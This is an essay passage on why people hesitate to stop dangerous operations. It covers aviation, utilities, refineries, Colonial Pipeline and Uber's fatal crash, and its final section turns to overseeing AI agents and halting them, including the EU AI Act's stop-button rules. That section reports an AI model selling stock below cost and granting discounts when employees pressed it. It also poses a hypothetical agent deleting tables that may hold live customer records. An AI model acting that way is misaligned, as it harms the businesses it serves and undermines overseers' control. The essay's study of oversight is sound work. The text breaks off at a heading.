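Investigators start work after something has gone wrong, so they mostly see cases in which nobody stopped in time. Suppose, with invented figures, that operators across an industry recognise a real danger 1,000 times a year. They stop promptly 950 times and hesitate 50 times, and one hesitation in five ends in an accident. Investigators then write ten reports, all describing hesitation. If operators hesitated 500 times instead, hesitation would be ten times as common, but all 100 reports would still describe it.

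Accident records alone can make airline crews who crash seem unusually unwilling to abandon a landing, but crews on ordinary flights also rarely do so when their airline's rules require it. Abandoning a landing is called a "go-around", and it means breaking off the approach and climbing away to try again or divert. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) cites an analysis of 76 accidents and serious incidents during approach and landing. The crews had started a go-around in only 17% of them, which was fewer than the analysts expected. In ordinary flying, crews go around in only about 3% of the cases where the rules require it. The comparison is rough, because some of the 76 approaches may not have required a go-around, and a go-around can itself end in an accident.

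Hindsight also distorts how investigators view the cases they do see. They start from the explosion and work backwards, so they know which warnings mattered. The operators at Toledo had to pick out the important alarms from thousands of others without knowing how the day would end. To judge how strong a warning was, an investigator needs to know how often the same warning appeared on days when nothing happened. Similarly, a witness who remembers having a bad feeling before an accident may have had the same feeling most weeks.

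### What workers say about stopping

Researchers can also ask people about their work in general. For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (2018), Weber, MacGregor and colleagues held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. The researchers concluded that whether workers stop depends on procedural, social and technical circumstances as well as their own willingness. They identified obstacles including fear of how others would respond, disagreement about the risk, and concerns about job security. A written stop-work policy helped, because workers could cite it as their reason.

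These obstacles resemble those on the Energy Institute's list, but a focus group cannot show how often they prevent a stop. David Provan, one of the researchers, says in *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, that the team never observed a decision to stop as it happened. Participants may also remember a tense argument with a supervisor more easily than routine stops that nobody questioned.

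Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil (2026), has surveyed workers every other year since 2001, and 6,349 people answered in 2025. They rated 14 of the 39 statements about health and safety more favourably than workers had in 2023, and one less favourably. But Havtil also reports that more than 40% of employees, offshore and onshore, said inadequate maintenance had made their workplace less safe. In an older survey by the same regulator, one respondent in ten admitted that jobs had started without the agreed measures to reduce risk, newsinenglish.no reported. Starting a job without those measures is closer to a failure to stop work than poor maintenance is, but some of those workers may have thought the measures unnecessary.

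The 2025 answers represent only about a quarter of the hours worked offshore. Workers who didn't respond might be more content or more afraid to complain, so we cannot tell which way the results are biased. Even if everyone responded, workers could report only the dangers they noticed and the hesitation they were willing to admit. The surveys at Chevron's Richmond refinery recorded whether employees said they would stop unsafe work, but not how many had stopped it when they needed to.

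### Crews that stopped all the time

For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021), Jop Havinga spent three months at a water utility and went out with six repair crews, ten operators in all, to watch them fix leaks and burst mains. The researchers defined a stop broadly, as any case in which a crew decided not to finish a job at the assigned time with its usual members, or considered not doing so.

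By that definition, stopping was common. Operators working alone handed over some or all of the work on almost half the jobs Havinga watched. Two-person crews with an excavator stopped less often, but still more than once a week on average. They stopped because another crew had better tools, or because the job needed more people or would run past the end of the shift. Sometimes they put off a repair to avoid cutting off a neighbourhood's water around dinner time.

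When operators handed a job to a later crew, they thought of it as finding the best way to get the work done, not as a safety decision, even when the later crew could do the job more safely. They told the dispatchers what the job needed, and nobody asked them to justify handing it over. New operators learned the trade partly by discussing with each other which jobs to pass on.

Written rules had little direct effect. All but one of the crews said some items on their safety checklists were impossible to carry out, but they did not stop for that reason, because the next crew would have had the same problem. Havinga saw only one stop that followed from a checklist requirement. An operator called off a job, without opening the checklist, when he found it was inside a rail corridor, where he needed a railway observer.

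The crews were less willing to stop when stopping would cause more problems. They tended to carry on if customers had no water, if they would have to leave an open hole in the street, or if the job was urgent and no other crew was free. Operators at the most remote depot, who often heard what had happened to cancelled jobs, talked more about the extra work these made for colleagues. The stopping threshold predicts this pattern, although the researchers did not measure how much each factor mattered.

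Crews are also more likely to stop at a water utility, where handing over a leaking meter is cheap and easy to reverse, than at a refinery, where shutting down a crude unit is expensive and hard to reverse. Havinga took up the subject because he had noticed how often the crews were stopping, so his study may overstate how easily people stop, just as accident reports overstate how often they fail to. On the podcast he accepted that there are probably many difficult decisions to stop as well. But his observations are evidence against the idea that people are naturally reluctant to interrupt any job they have started.

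### Paying people to land

Causse, Dehais and colleagues (2013), in *The effects of emotion on pilot decision-making*, changed the penalty for a false stop in a simplified landing task to see whether people behaved differently. Twelve volunteers, none of them pilots, looked at a display of an aircraft's position relative to the correct path and chose whether to land or go around. Another six did the task in a brain scanner. Some displays made the right choice obvious, while in others a landing had an even chance of success.

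In some runs the volunteers learned only whether they had chosen correctly. In others they also won or lost money.

| Choice | If a landing would succeed | If a landing would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Win €5 | Lose €2 |
| Go around | Lose €5 | Lose €2 |

The volunteers made riskier choices when money was involved. *Reward and Uncertainty Favor Risky Decision-Making in Pilots* reports the same result from a related experiment, and the effect was strongest when the display was ambiguous.

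These experiments have an advantage over accident reports because the researchers set the cost themselves and compared choices with and without it. But the payments in the 2013 experiment were extreme. If p is the probability that a landing would fail, landing earns 5 − 7p euros on average and going around earns 3p − 5. Landing therefore pays better unless failure is certain, in which case both choices lose €2. Measured against a successful landing, F in the earlier formula is €10 and M and J are both €7, so the stopping threshold is 100%.

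A volunteer who cared only about money should never have gone around in the ambiguous cases. The researchers had also told volunteers that safety was essential, and showed them a safety score after each run. The experiment therefore shows that people will trade some safety for money when every stop loses money. It does not measure how long the prospect of a reprimand would delay a refinery operator. Causse and colleagues defend the payments by saying that crashes are rare, while a go-around always has some drawback. That is a fair description of a pilot's experience, but a €2 penalty does not reflect how serious a crash is, which is the main reason to stop.

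### Three go-arounds in a hundred

Airlines have the best counts of real decisions, because they can use flight data to study approaches that ended well. An approach is "unstable" if, below a set height, the aircraft is too fast, off its path, descending too quickly or not ready to land. Most airlines then require a go-around. About 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews go around in only about 3% of those, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). So in 100,000 approaches, about 4,000 would be unstable, and crews would continue about 3,880 of them.

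Behrend, Dehais and Koechlin cite a similar figure from the International Air Transport Association, an airline trade body. But the rate varies by hazard. Causse and colleagues cite a study of 2,000 approaches during thunderstorms in which about two crews in three continued to land.

The airlines also count in different ways. Blajev and Curtis report that most policies require a go-around when the aircraft exceeds any one limit, but monitoring programmes often flag an approach only when it exceeds two or more. The published counts therefore probably leave out many mild cases. A couple of airlines said privately that their crews went around nearly every time the rules required it. If so, the 3% is not a fixed feature of how pilots behave.

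The Presage Group, a consultancy where Curtis works, surveyed 2,340 pilots to find out why crews continue unstable approaches. It mainly attributes the decision to poorer situational awareness, which it measures with its own nine-part model. The firm has an interest in that conclusion, so the pilots' answers to more specific questions are more useful. Some pilots had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach in the previous five years, and Presage randomly assigned them to recall one or the other.

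| Pilots' answers | Recalled a go-around | Recalled landing |
|---|---|---|
| How risky the approach seemed (out of 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Expected company support for a go-around (out of 6) | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Influence of commercial pressure to land (out of 4) | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| Influence of peer or professional pressure to land (out of 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Company reprimands pilots for going around | 7% | 4% |
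| Company reprimands pilots for landing from an unstable approach | 50% | 45% |

Fear of official blame for a needless go-around seems to have been a minor reason for landing. Hardly any pilots thought their company reprimanded people for going around, and most expected it to support them. Commercial pressure was weak in both groups, though it may be stronger at some airlines. Causse and colleagues mention a defunct airline that paid passengers a dollar for each minute of delay until one of its crews crashed while trying to land through a thunderstorm.

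Most of the pilots who landed thought that the approach was not very dangerous. Their colleagues may have contributed to this view, since across the whole survey only 13% of those who recalled landing remembered anyone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 56% of those who recalled a go-around. Pilots who landed were also more likely to say that the authority structure in the cockpit had inhibited them from calling for a go-around. Fewer than half expected a reprimand for landing, so breaking the rule also carried little personal risk.

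Hindsight may explain some of the difference in perceived risk, because a pilot who landed safely knows that the approach ended well and may remember it as less risky than it seemed at the time. Conditions also tended to be worse in the go-arounds. Pilots reported poor visibility in 19% of go-arounds and 10% of landings, and a contaminated runway, such as a wet or icy one, in 12% of go-arounds and 6% of landings. The crews who went around may therefore have judged the risk correctly. On reflection, though, the pilots who had landed leaned towards agreeing that they should not have landed.

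### Why a safe landing does not settle the matter

Unstable approaches rarely end in accidents, which supports the pilots who think the rules are too strict. When Presage asked pilots for their own limits, they said they could still correct their speed and rate of descent as low as about 500 feet, below the 1,000-foot limit many airlines use. Blajev and Curtis partly agree. They think the existing guidelines may encourage go-arounds when landing would carry very little risk, and they proposed new guidelines.

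Go-arounds also carry risk. Crews reported that about one in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Some of the 97% who continued the approach may therefore have made the right choice, even though they broke the rule.

But landing can be the wrong decision even when almost all such landings end safely. Suppose, with invented figures, that a go-around costs $5,000 in fuel, delay and added risk, and an accident costs $100 million. The airline's stopping threshold is then an accident risk of about one in 20,000. If one unstable landing in 10,000 ended in an accident, 99.99% would end safely, but the airline should still want a go-around every time. A pilot who made 300 such landings in a career would have a 97% chance of avoiding an accident, and could reasonably feel that experience had proved the rule wrong.

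The possible benefit of more go-arounds is large but uncertain. The foundation found that a go-around could have prevented 83% of runway excursions (aircraft leaving the runway) over 16 years. The report says this means go-arounds could prevent 54% of all accidents, but that appears to apply the 83% to every approach and landing accident, which make up 65% of the total. Applying it only to runway excursions, which were 33% of accidents, would give about 27%. However, the report also cites a separate analysis that found go-arounds could prevent more than 80% of all approach and landing accidents, which would support the higher figure. Just over half of the landing excursions followed a stable approach, so always following the rule on unstable approaches would not have prevented those.

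The 3% therefore measures how often crews followed a rule. It does not show that the other 97% recognised a danger and were unwilling to act on it, because most of the pilots who described landing did not think they were in much danger.

### Seventy minutes at Colonial Pipeline

In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline promptly shut down its pipeline, which carried nearly half of the fuel used on the East Coast, and the shutdown caused fuel shortages across the eastern United States. Blount (2021), the company's chief executive, told Congress in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* that an employee found a ransom note on the office computer network just before 5 am on 7 May. The employee told the operations supervisor in the control centre, who ordered the whole pipeline stopped. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had confirmed by 6:10 that all 5,500 miles were shut down.

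Blount says that the shutdown took about fifteen minutes, but it began about 55 minutes after the employee found the note. He does not say when the supervisor gave the order, so the staff may have spent some of that time deliberating and some preparing. They took about 70 minutes in all, while the controllers in the three pipeline leaks took more than eleven hours to shut their lines down for good.

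The supervisor was also stopping something much more expensive. Drivers bought fuel in a panic, filling stations ran dry and prices rose. The company began restarting its lines on the evening of 12 May and announced the next day that the entire system had restarted, according to the Department of Energy's *Colonial Pipeline Cyber Incident*. When the staff stopped the pipeline, they did not know whether the attackers had reached the computers that controlled it, and they wanted to keep the malicious software from spreading there.

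One reason may be that a ransom note is harder to explain away than a leak alarm. The staff could be sure somebody had attacked the company, even if they did not know how far the attack had gone. Blount also said that everyone in the company had the authority to stop work and that the staff had followed their training. He was defending the company's conduct, so he had reason to describe the response favourably.

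Senators questioned him closely about a weakly protected account and the $4.4 million ransom he had agreed to pay. In the hearing record, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2022), Senator Rob Portman called disconnecting the operational system "an appropriate response", even though the supervisor's decision had caused enormous disruption to prevent a harm that might never have occurred.

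Colonial shows that people do not always hesitate when a shutdown will be expensive. But it is one case, which came to public attention because the stop was so disruptive, and it is not enough to estimate how often people act this quickly. The airline and water utility figures do not provide an estimate for refineries, pipelines or power stations either, because the utility crews usually lost little by stopping and the pilots who landed mostly saw little danger. Nobody has counted how often plant operators recognise a danger when a stop would be expensive, or how often they then hold back.

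## What makes people readier to stop?

Without a count of how often operators hold back, we can't tell how much any remedy helps. But each remedy changes a particular part of what operators weigh when deciding whether to stop, so we can check whether it addresses the reasons people gave for not stopping. We can also look at how it has worked at companies that already had it.

### Limits fixed in advance

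A company can decide beforehand that operators must shut a unit down when a reading passes a certain value. The people who set this limit have time to weigh the full consequences of an accident. An operator who stops at the limit is following an instruction, so colleagues have little to criticise, while one who keeps running is visibly breaking a rule. The safety researcher Jan Hayes (2012), in *Use of safety barriers in operational safety decision making*, notes that such limits often mean staff don't have to weigh safety against production on the spot. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins, in *Professor Andrew Hopkins' Working Papers*, argues that companies need to turn risk management into compliance with rules, and would extend this to decisions about investment and design.

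A rule can also settle what to do when information is missing. In 1898 the Metropolitan Railway in London had its guards clip small explosive charges to the track behind a stalled train. Perez recounts that a driver who ran over one had to stop, then go on cautiously and treat the absence of a further signal as a danger signal. Enbridge's staff did the opposite at Marshall when they lost interest in a leak alarm because it had cleared.

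However, fixed limits failed in several of the earlier cases. Enbridge had a ten-minute limit, but its staff found a draft procedure that gave them longer. Beta's controllers restarted their pump seven times despite an instruction in bold red letters. Airline crews obey the go-around rule in only about 3% of unstable approaches. In each case, people could exceed the limit without immediate consequences, and they had an explanation for why it did not apply.

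After that happens often enough, people stop taking the limit seriously. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, in a bulletin for plant workers (CCPS, 2015), describes two incidents at very different plants. Before each incident, the process had exceeded its specified safe limits, and staff had come to accept the abnormal conditions. Either nobody investigated them, or nobody carried out what the investigators recommended.

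A limit must also be based on something people can measure. Davis-Besse's procedure depended on a water level that nobody could read accurately on the control-room gauge. No set of limits covers every combination of faults, so operators still have to use judgement in situations the rule-writers did not foresee.

Hayes studied experienced managers at a chemical plant, a nuclear power station and an air traffic control organisation. When something abnormal happened, they set their own limit for that situation, which she calls a "line in the sand". They based it on which safety barriers were still working rather than on a calculation of risk from first principles. For example, a manager might decide to keep a unit running with one cooling pump out of service, but to shut it down if the second pump faltered or the first was not working again by three o'clock.

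Such a line addresses repeated short delays because the manager sets the deadline before becoming attached to waiting. Colleagues can also hold the manager to it. Hayes suggests turning the practice into a written procedure, which would let others audit the decisions. After the Deepwater Horizon accident, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board similarly argued that losing a critical barrier should justify a stop even when the danger is not imminent, since a plant with several barriers seldom looks to be in imminent danger until most of them have gone.

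Most of the evidence that these lines work comes from the people who draw them. In *Operational Decision-making in High-hazard Organizations*, Hayes (2013) examines stories told by front-line managers at the three organisations, which she presents as highly reliable. Managers may remember the lines they kept better than the ones they moved, and the study had no comparison group of managers who drew no line. The night at Davis-Besse shows how easily a line can be crossed, since the shift supervisor kept waiting after the operations superintendent had given him a one-minute limit.

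### Backing the person who stopped

Managers can instead try to reduce the consequences of an unnecessary shutdown for the person who orders it. The Energy Institute advises them to say plainly that shutting down is acceptable when in doubt, to give operators feedback without "hidden messages", and to accept that people who err on the side of safety will sometimes make costly mistakes. Its suggested warning signs include any penalty, "however minor", for someone who shut a plant down.

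In the earlier invented example, removing four-fifths of the operator's blame for a false trip would lower the stopping threshold from 17% to about 4%, a large improvement but still ten times the company's own threshold.

The Energy Institute's two examples of people who stopped are weak evidence that backing makes people readier to stop. The story of the shift manager who twice shut down a batch plant comes from Hayes's book, so it is not independent support for her findings. It also does not include his superiors' reaction, so it does not show that backing influenced him.

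After the two offshore operators halted a compressor start-up over a leaking plug, the vice president of the business unit praised the crew and visibly supported what they had done. This probably reassured their colleagues, but it cannot explain why the two operators stopped, because it came after the decision. The stop was also easy to praise because anybody could see the leak.

Operators learn from how managers treat a stop that turns out to have been unnecessary. At one unnamed chemical plant that had a runaway reaction, second-guessing alone had apparently been enough to deter an operator from stopping the process. The Center for Chemical Process Safety tells leaders to avoid second-guessing people who stop a process, and instead to compliment them, find out why they did it and deal with the cause.

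A written agreement can strengthen the promise. In 2021 the United Steelworkers union and the Delaware City refinery agreed that employees who stop a job in good faith lose no pay or seniority, even if there turns out to have been no hazard. According to United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022), a union agreement with the steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs goes further by sending disputes straight to an arbitrator. The employee stays off the job until the arbitrator rules. At Chevron Phillips Chemical, work cannot resume until the affected staff agree.

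These terms remove the formal penalties, such as the six hours' pay that the men in the Whirlpool case lost, but they can't prevent informal disapproval, such as a colleague's joke or a manager's sigh. The union has an interest in recommending agreements it negotiates, and its guide includes no figures on whether workers stop more often under them.

Backing also does little for people who do not see much danger, as the survey of airline pilots suggested.

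### California's refinery rule

After the Richmond fire, California gave refinery workers clearer legal authority to stop dangerous work. Its rule took effect on 1 October 2017 and gave employers 90 days to set up three kinds of authority. Any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious injury. Any employee may recommend that the operator in charge of a unit shut it down, partly or completely, and the qualified operator in charge may order the shutdown.

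The ground for a shutdown is a "process safety hazard", meaning one that could cause a major incident, death or serious physical harm. This is much broader than the ground for refusing work under federal law, which requires immediate danger. The employer must record every recommendation and every shutdown.

United Steelworkers read the rule as letting the operator act without approval from refinery management. The clause doesn't mention approval, but the authority it grants would mean little if the operator had to ask first. AIChE calls waiting for management approval before taking emergency measures "an absolute worst practice". Federal law already gives crane operators on construction sites similar authority to stop handling a load whenever there is a safety concern, until a qualified person has resolved it.

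The rule would probably have mattered most at Richmond in 2010, when a jet-fuel line leaked for two days while operators objected. Under the new rule, the operator in charge could have shut the unit down. In the 2012 fire, a worried employee could have formally recommended a shutdown, but the recommendation would have gone to an operator who had already judged the leak too small for one. A written record might have made that operator reconsider, since it would show afterwards who had given the warning. However, the rule requires the employer to record its response only to written hazard reports, not to shutdown recommendations.

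Authority to stop a process also helps little if operators don't know when to use it. AIChE describes an audit of a plant whose process could run out of control. The operator at the control board did not know the warning signs, how fast the reaction would accelerate, or the highest safe temperature and pressure. He had not worried about this because the process was in a sealed room, but when the auditor asked whether the room could withstand the reactor failing, he said he had never thought of that.

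There appears to be no published evidence on whether the California rule changed behaviour. The union's guide, published almost five years after the rule took effect, reproduces the text and recommends it as a model, but includes no count of shutdowns or recommendations. Refineries must keep records that could provide one, but this requirement began with the rule, so there may be no comparable records from before 2017. A rise in shutdowns could also mean that equipment was getting worse. The number of recommendations operators accepted and what inspectors found after each shutdown would be more informative.

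Lawmakers must also choose whether to make stopping work a right or a duty. The US rule for offshore work gives all personnel "the responsibility and authority" to stop work when danger is imminent. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board objected that companies could then blame workers for not stopping, and that some workers might avoid noticing hazards to stay out of trouble. Britain imposes no such duty on offshore safety representatives. In Norway, a safety representative who halts work is not liable for the employer's losses, a protection similar to what the 2003 blackout task force wanted for grid operators.

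### Two accidents on one escalator

Anybody is allowed to stop an escalator, but people have to think of doing it. In the fatal accident near Boston mentioned earlier, Steven McCluskey's clothing caught in an escalator at Davis station on 27 February 2026. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* reports that more than a dozen commuters walked past him. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on, according to Perez, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. Some riders clearly wanted to help, but the escalator ran until a transit employee stopped it.

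The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, and a rider stopped it within about two minutes. The woman went to hospital with a hand injury. Elevator World's *MBTA Escalators Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026) notes that the authority praised the rider and repeated that any member of the public may press the button.

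One case before the campaign and one after are very little evidence that it worked. If riders would have pressed the button promptly in 70% of such accidents without the campaign, there was already a 70% chance of a quick stop in July. The February case drew attention because it went so badly, and after an unusually bad result the next one is likely to be better anyway.

The two accidents also differed in where bystanders were. In July the person who pressed the button was just ahead of the woman on the escalator, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), and so was close to both her and the button at the bottom. In February many of the passersby were on an adjacent staircase. News coverage of McCluskey's death, which included surveillance video, may also have taught people about the button as effectively as the campaign did.

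A third case is mildly encouraging. In June, passers-by stopped another escalator that had caught someone's loose clothing, and rescuers freed the person unharmed, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). But even if the campaign had raised prompt stops from 70% to 90%, a good chance of detecting the change would require data on roughly 60 accidents before the campaign and 60 after.

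Encouraging people to press a button may also produce more needless stops, and nobody has reported whether that happened in Boston. Perez notes that the British rail operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. The campaign would still be worthwhile despite such delays if it saved a life, but a fair test would have to count both needless stops and failures to stop when necessary.

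### Letting instruments decide

An automatic trip removes the operator from the decision, so fear of a reprimand cannot delay the shutdown. It also suits dangers that develop faster than a person can think. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, has separate principles for starting safety systems automatically and for the time people need to intervene. *Early initiation of safety systems* is its guidance to inspectors on applying them.

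But sensors make mistakes too. Suppose that in any shift a sensor has a 1% chance of signalling a danger that isn't there, and a 1% chance of missing a real one. Engineers can reduce these errors by installing several sensors and choosing how many must agree before the plant shuts down automatically.

With two sensors, the plant could trip if either one signals. It then avoids a false trip only if both stay quiet, so the chance of a false trip is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%. It misses a real danger only if both sensors miss it, which has a chance of 0.01², or 0.01%. If both must signal before the plant trips, the chance of a false trip falls to 0.01% and the chance of missing a real danger rises to about 2%.

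With three sensors, the plant could trip when any two agree. A false trip then needs at least two simultaneous errors. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, plus 0.01³ for all three at once, or about 0.03%. The chance of missing a real danger is the same.

| What trips the plant | False trip | Missed stop |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | About 2% | 0.01% |
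| Both of two | 0.01% | About 2% |
| Any two of three | About 0.03% | About 0.03% |

The invented costs from earlier show why a company might pay for a third sensor. A false trip cost $2 million, an accident cost $500 million, and the danger arose in one shift out of a thousand. With one sensor, mistakes would cost an average of about $25,000 a shift. A system that tripped when either of two sensors detected danger would be much safer, but its mistakes would cost about $40,000 a shift, nearly all of it from false trips. If the system tripped only when at least two of three sensors detected danger, mistakes would cost less than $1,000 a shift.

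Voting also makes a signal easier to believe. When a single sensor signals, the chance that the danger is real is about 9%, below the reluctant operator's threshold of 17%. When two of three sensors agree, the chance is about 77%. So even a plant that leaves the final decision to a person could reduce hesitation by giving that person better evidence.

All of this assumes that the sensors fail independently. If one error in ten has a cause that affects every sensor, such as a cloud of steam or a technician who miscalibrates them all, the chance of a false trip under two-of-three voting rises from 0.03% to about 0.12%. For the plant that trips on either of two sensors, the chance of missing a real danger rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%. Adding more sensors of the same kind in the same place does little to prevent these shared errors, so engineers may combine different types, such as a pressure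 gauge and a thermometer.

An attacker can also sabotage the system that acts on the signals. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers designed it to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. Perez notes that people discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

### Who sets the trip, and who can switch it off

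Someone has to choose the reading at which an automatic system shuts the plant down, and someone can usually bypass it. Both face the same choice as an operator deciding whether to shut the plant down by hand. People will complain if the system is so sensitive that it stops the plant needlessly, but if it is too tolerant, an accident may follow years later, when few will remember who chose the setting.

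There are good reasons to bypass a trip temporarily. Technicians need to test sensors without stopping the plant, and some readings are abnormal during every startup. But people usually decide on a bypass when they see no sign of danger and clearly remember the inconvenience of a recent false trip.

At Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, an automatic control was supposed to keep a reactive chemical out of a vessel until the solvent inside was hot enough. The heater had long struggled to reach that temperature, so operators routinely bypassed the control during startups. They did so again in August 2008. The chemical built up and reacted out of control, and the explosion killed two workers. In its 2011 report, the US Chemical Safety Board also found that the company had begun the restart too early under pressure to resume production. Without the bypass, operators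 would have had to delay each startup until somebody fixed the heater.

Mike Williams, the chief electronics technician on the Deepwater Horizon, testified that the rig's general alarm was set not to sound automatically, because managers did not want false alarms waking people at night. Transocean, which owned the rig, defended the setting as normal practice that left crew members to sound the alarm themselves. But this required the crew to make a judgement that the automatic system was meant to spare them. The US Coast Guard's 2011 report on the disaster lists bypassed gas alarms and automatic shutdown systems among the rig's failings.

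Uber's engineers faced the problem with their self-driving cars. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation in 2019.

The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

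Uber had programmed the car not to brake hard for one second after reaching that conclusion, because the engineers worried that false alarms could make it brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator could take over. The car sounded a warning and began to slow only 0.2 seconds before it hit her at 39 miles an hour.

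The worry was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard in traffic for no reason may cause a crash. The delay also mattered less than the software's misjudgment of what it saw, which had already lost more than four seconds. Full braking at 1.2 seconds would probably have slowed the impact without preventing it. But the engineers had in effect raised the car's stopping threshold to avoid false trips, and they relied on a person to step in when the car didn't stop.

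The operator was watching a television programme on her phone. The Board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Her job was to monitor a car that rarely needed her to intervene, and Uber did little to check that she was paying attention.

The car, a Volvo, also came with its own emergency braking. Uber had set this to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, so that the two systems would not interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

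After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's braking system on while its own software was driving. It could presumably have done both earlier, though its cars would have braked needlessly more often. An operator's reluctance to press a button leaves no record, but engineers make these choices in advance and in writing, so a reviewer can find the setting and question it before anybody gets hurt.

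## Would people overseeing AI agents face the same pressures?

Companies that use AI agents often rely on a person to step in, much as Uber relied on one when its software did not stop the car. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can run commands, edit files or place orders itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine in 2025. Claude found products that employees wanted and managed the stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and offered steep discounts when employees prompted it. The machine lost money over the month. The sums were trivial, but it is hard to say at which sale somebody should have stepped in.

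### Who can stop an agent

The model inside an agent only produces output, such as a request to delete a file. A separate program carries out the request. Perez points out that this program is ordinary software, so people can halt it by closing its account or revoking its password, for example. Several people may be able to stop it, and some of their options affect far more people than others.

| Who orders the stop | What usually halts | Who pays if the stop was needless |
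|---|---|---|
| The user who set the task | That user's agent | The user |
| An on-call engineer | The company's agents, or their access to one system | The company and its customers, and perhaps the engineer |
| An overseer the company appoints | The system the overseer watches | The company and its customers, and perhaps the overseer |
| The developer's management | The model, for every customer | The developer and all its customers |
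| A government | Whatever its law covers, often a service or a product on sale | The companies and their users |

An AI agent's user is often its only overseer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes people who must do their own work while approving the agent's actions, checking its results and foreseeing what could go wrong. A user working alone has no supervisor to fear, and a needless stop wastes only the user's own time.

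Governments have little power to halt a running AI system. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven included a binding requirement to stop a system. In South Korea, the head of a central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. No American law written for AI lets officials halt a system in operation, and the US government used an export-control order to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress the next month, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security halt a running system.

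### What the European rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires a way to stop some AI systems. Its rules for "high-risk" systems cover AI in listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice, and AI in certain regulated products. Under Article 14(4)(e), the company that supplies such a system must enable overseers to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The procedure must let the system come "to a halt in a safe state". The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording.

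Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend its use and inform the supplier or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. Deployers must also keep the system logs they control for at least six months.

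None of this applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, the rules will not cover many agents, because most count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain. The rules would probably cover an agent that helped to decide school admissions, but probably not one that moved a shop's customer records between databases.

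Perez argues that rules like these require the means to halt a system but do not specify who may order the halt, on what evidence, or what happens after a wrongful stop. The first criticism needs some qualification, since Article 26 requires that overseers have authority. But it leaves the employer to decide how much, much as the American rule on chemical plants does.

The criticism about evidence is stronger. The deployer decides for itself whether it has reason to suspect a risk, and monitors the system against instructions the supplier wrote. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 gives an overseer who halts a system needlessly the kind of protection that the 2003 blackout task force wanted for grid operators. Employment law may help in some countries, but an overseer can't learn from either article whether they could lose their job over a mistaken stop.

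### The argument from analogy

The case for expecting AI overseers to hesitate as plant operators sometimes do has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Needless stops are costly.
2. Much of the cost falls on the person who orders the stop.
3. Warnings are ambiguous.
4. When a stop prevents harm, nobody sees the harm it prevented.
5. Therefore, people who oversee AI agents will tend to stop them too late.

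In most of the refinery and pipeline accidents, people kept going mainly because they misread the danger. Only a few cases contain good evidence that somebody held back because of what a shutdown would cost. So even if overseers of AI agents were in exactly the same position as plant operators, we could not be confident that reluctance would be the main reason for their delays.

Researchers who study oversight expect some of the same pressures. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish noticing a problem from acting on it. Overseers can act only if they have the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and whether an intervention is feasible depends partly on the economic and reputational losses it would cause. They also warn that productivity targets may reward people for accepting an AI system's output quickly. Their framework came out of a seminar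 of specialists and draws on earlier research about automation. It lists what could prevent overseers from stopping a system but does not measure how often this happens.

In a hypothetical case, an online shop is moving its customer records to a new database, and twenty agents are copying, converting and checking them. The work takes 40 hours. One engineer is on call overnight and may stop the agents without asking anyone. In the 26th hour, an alert shows that one agent is deleting tables whose names the engineer does not recognise. The tables may be temporary copies the agent made earlier or live customer records.

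### What the stop would cost

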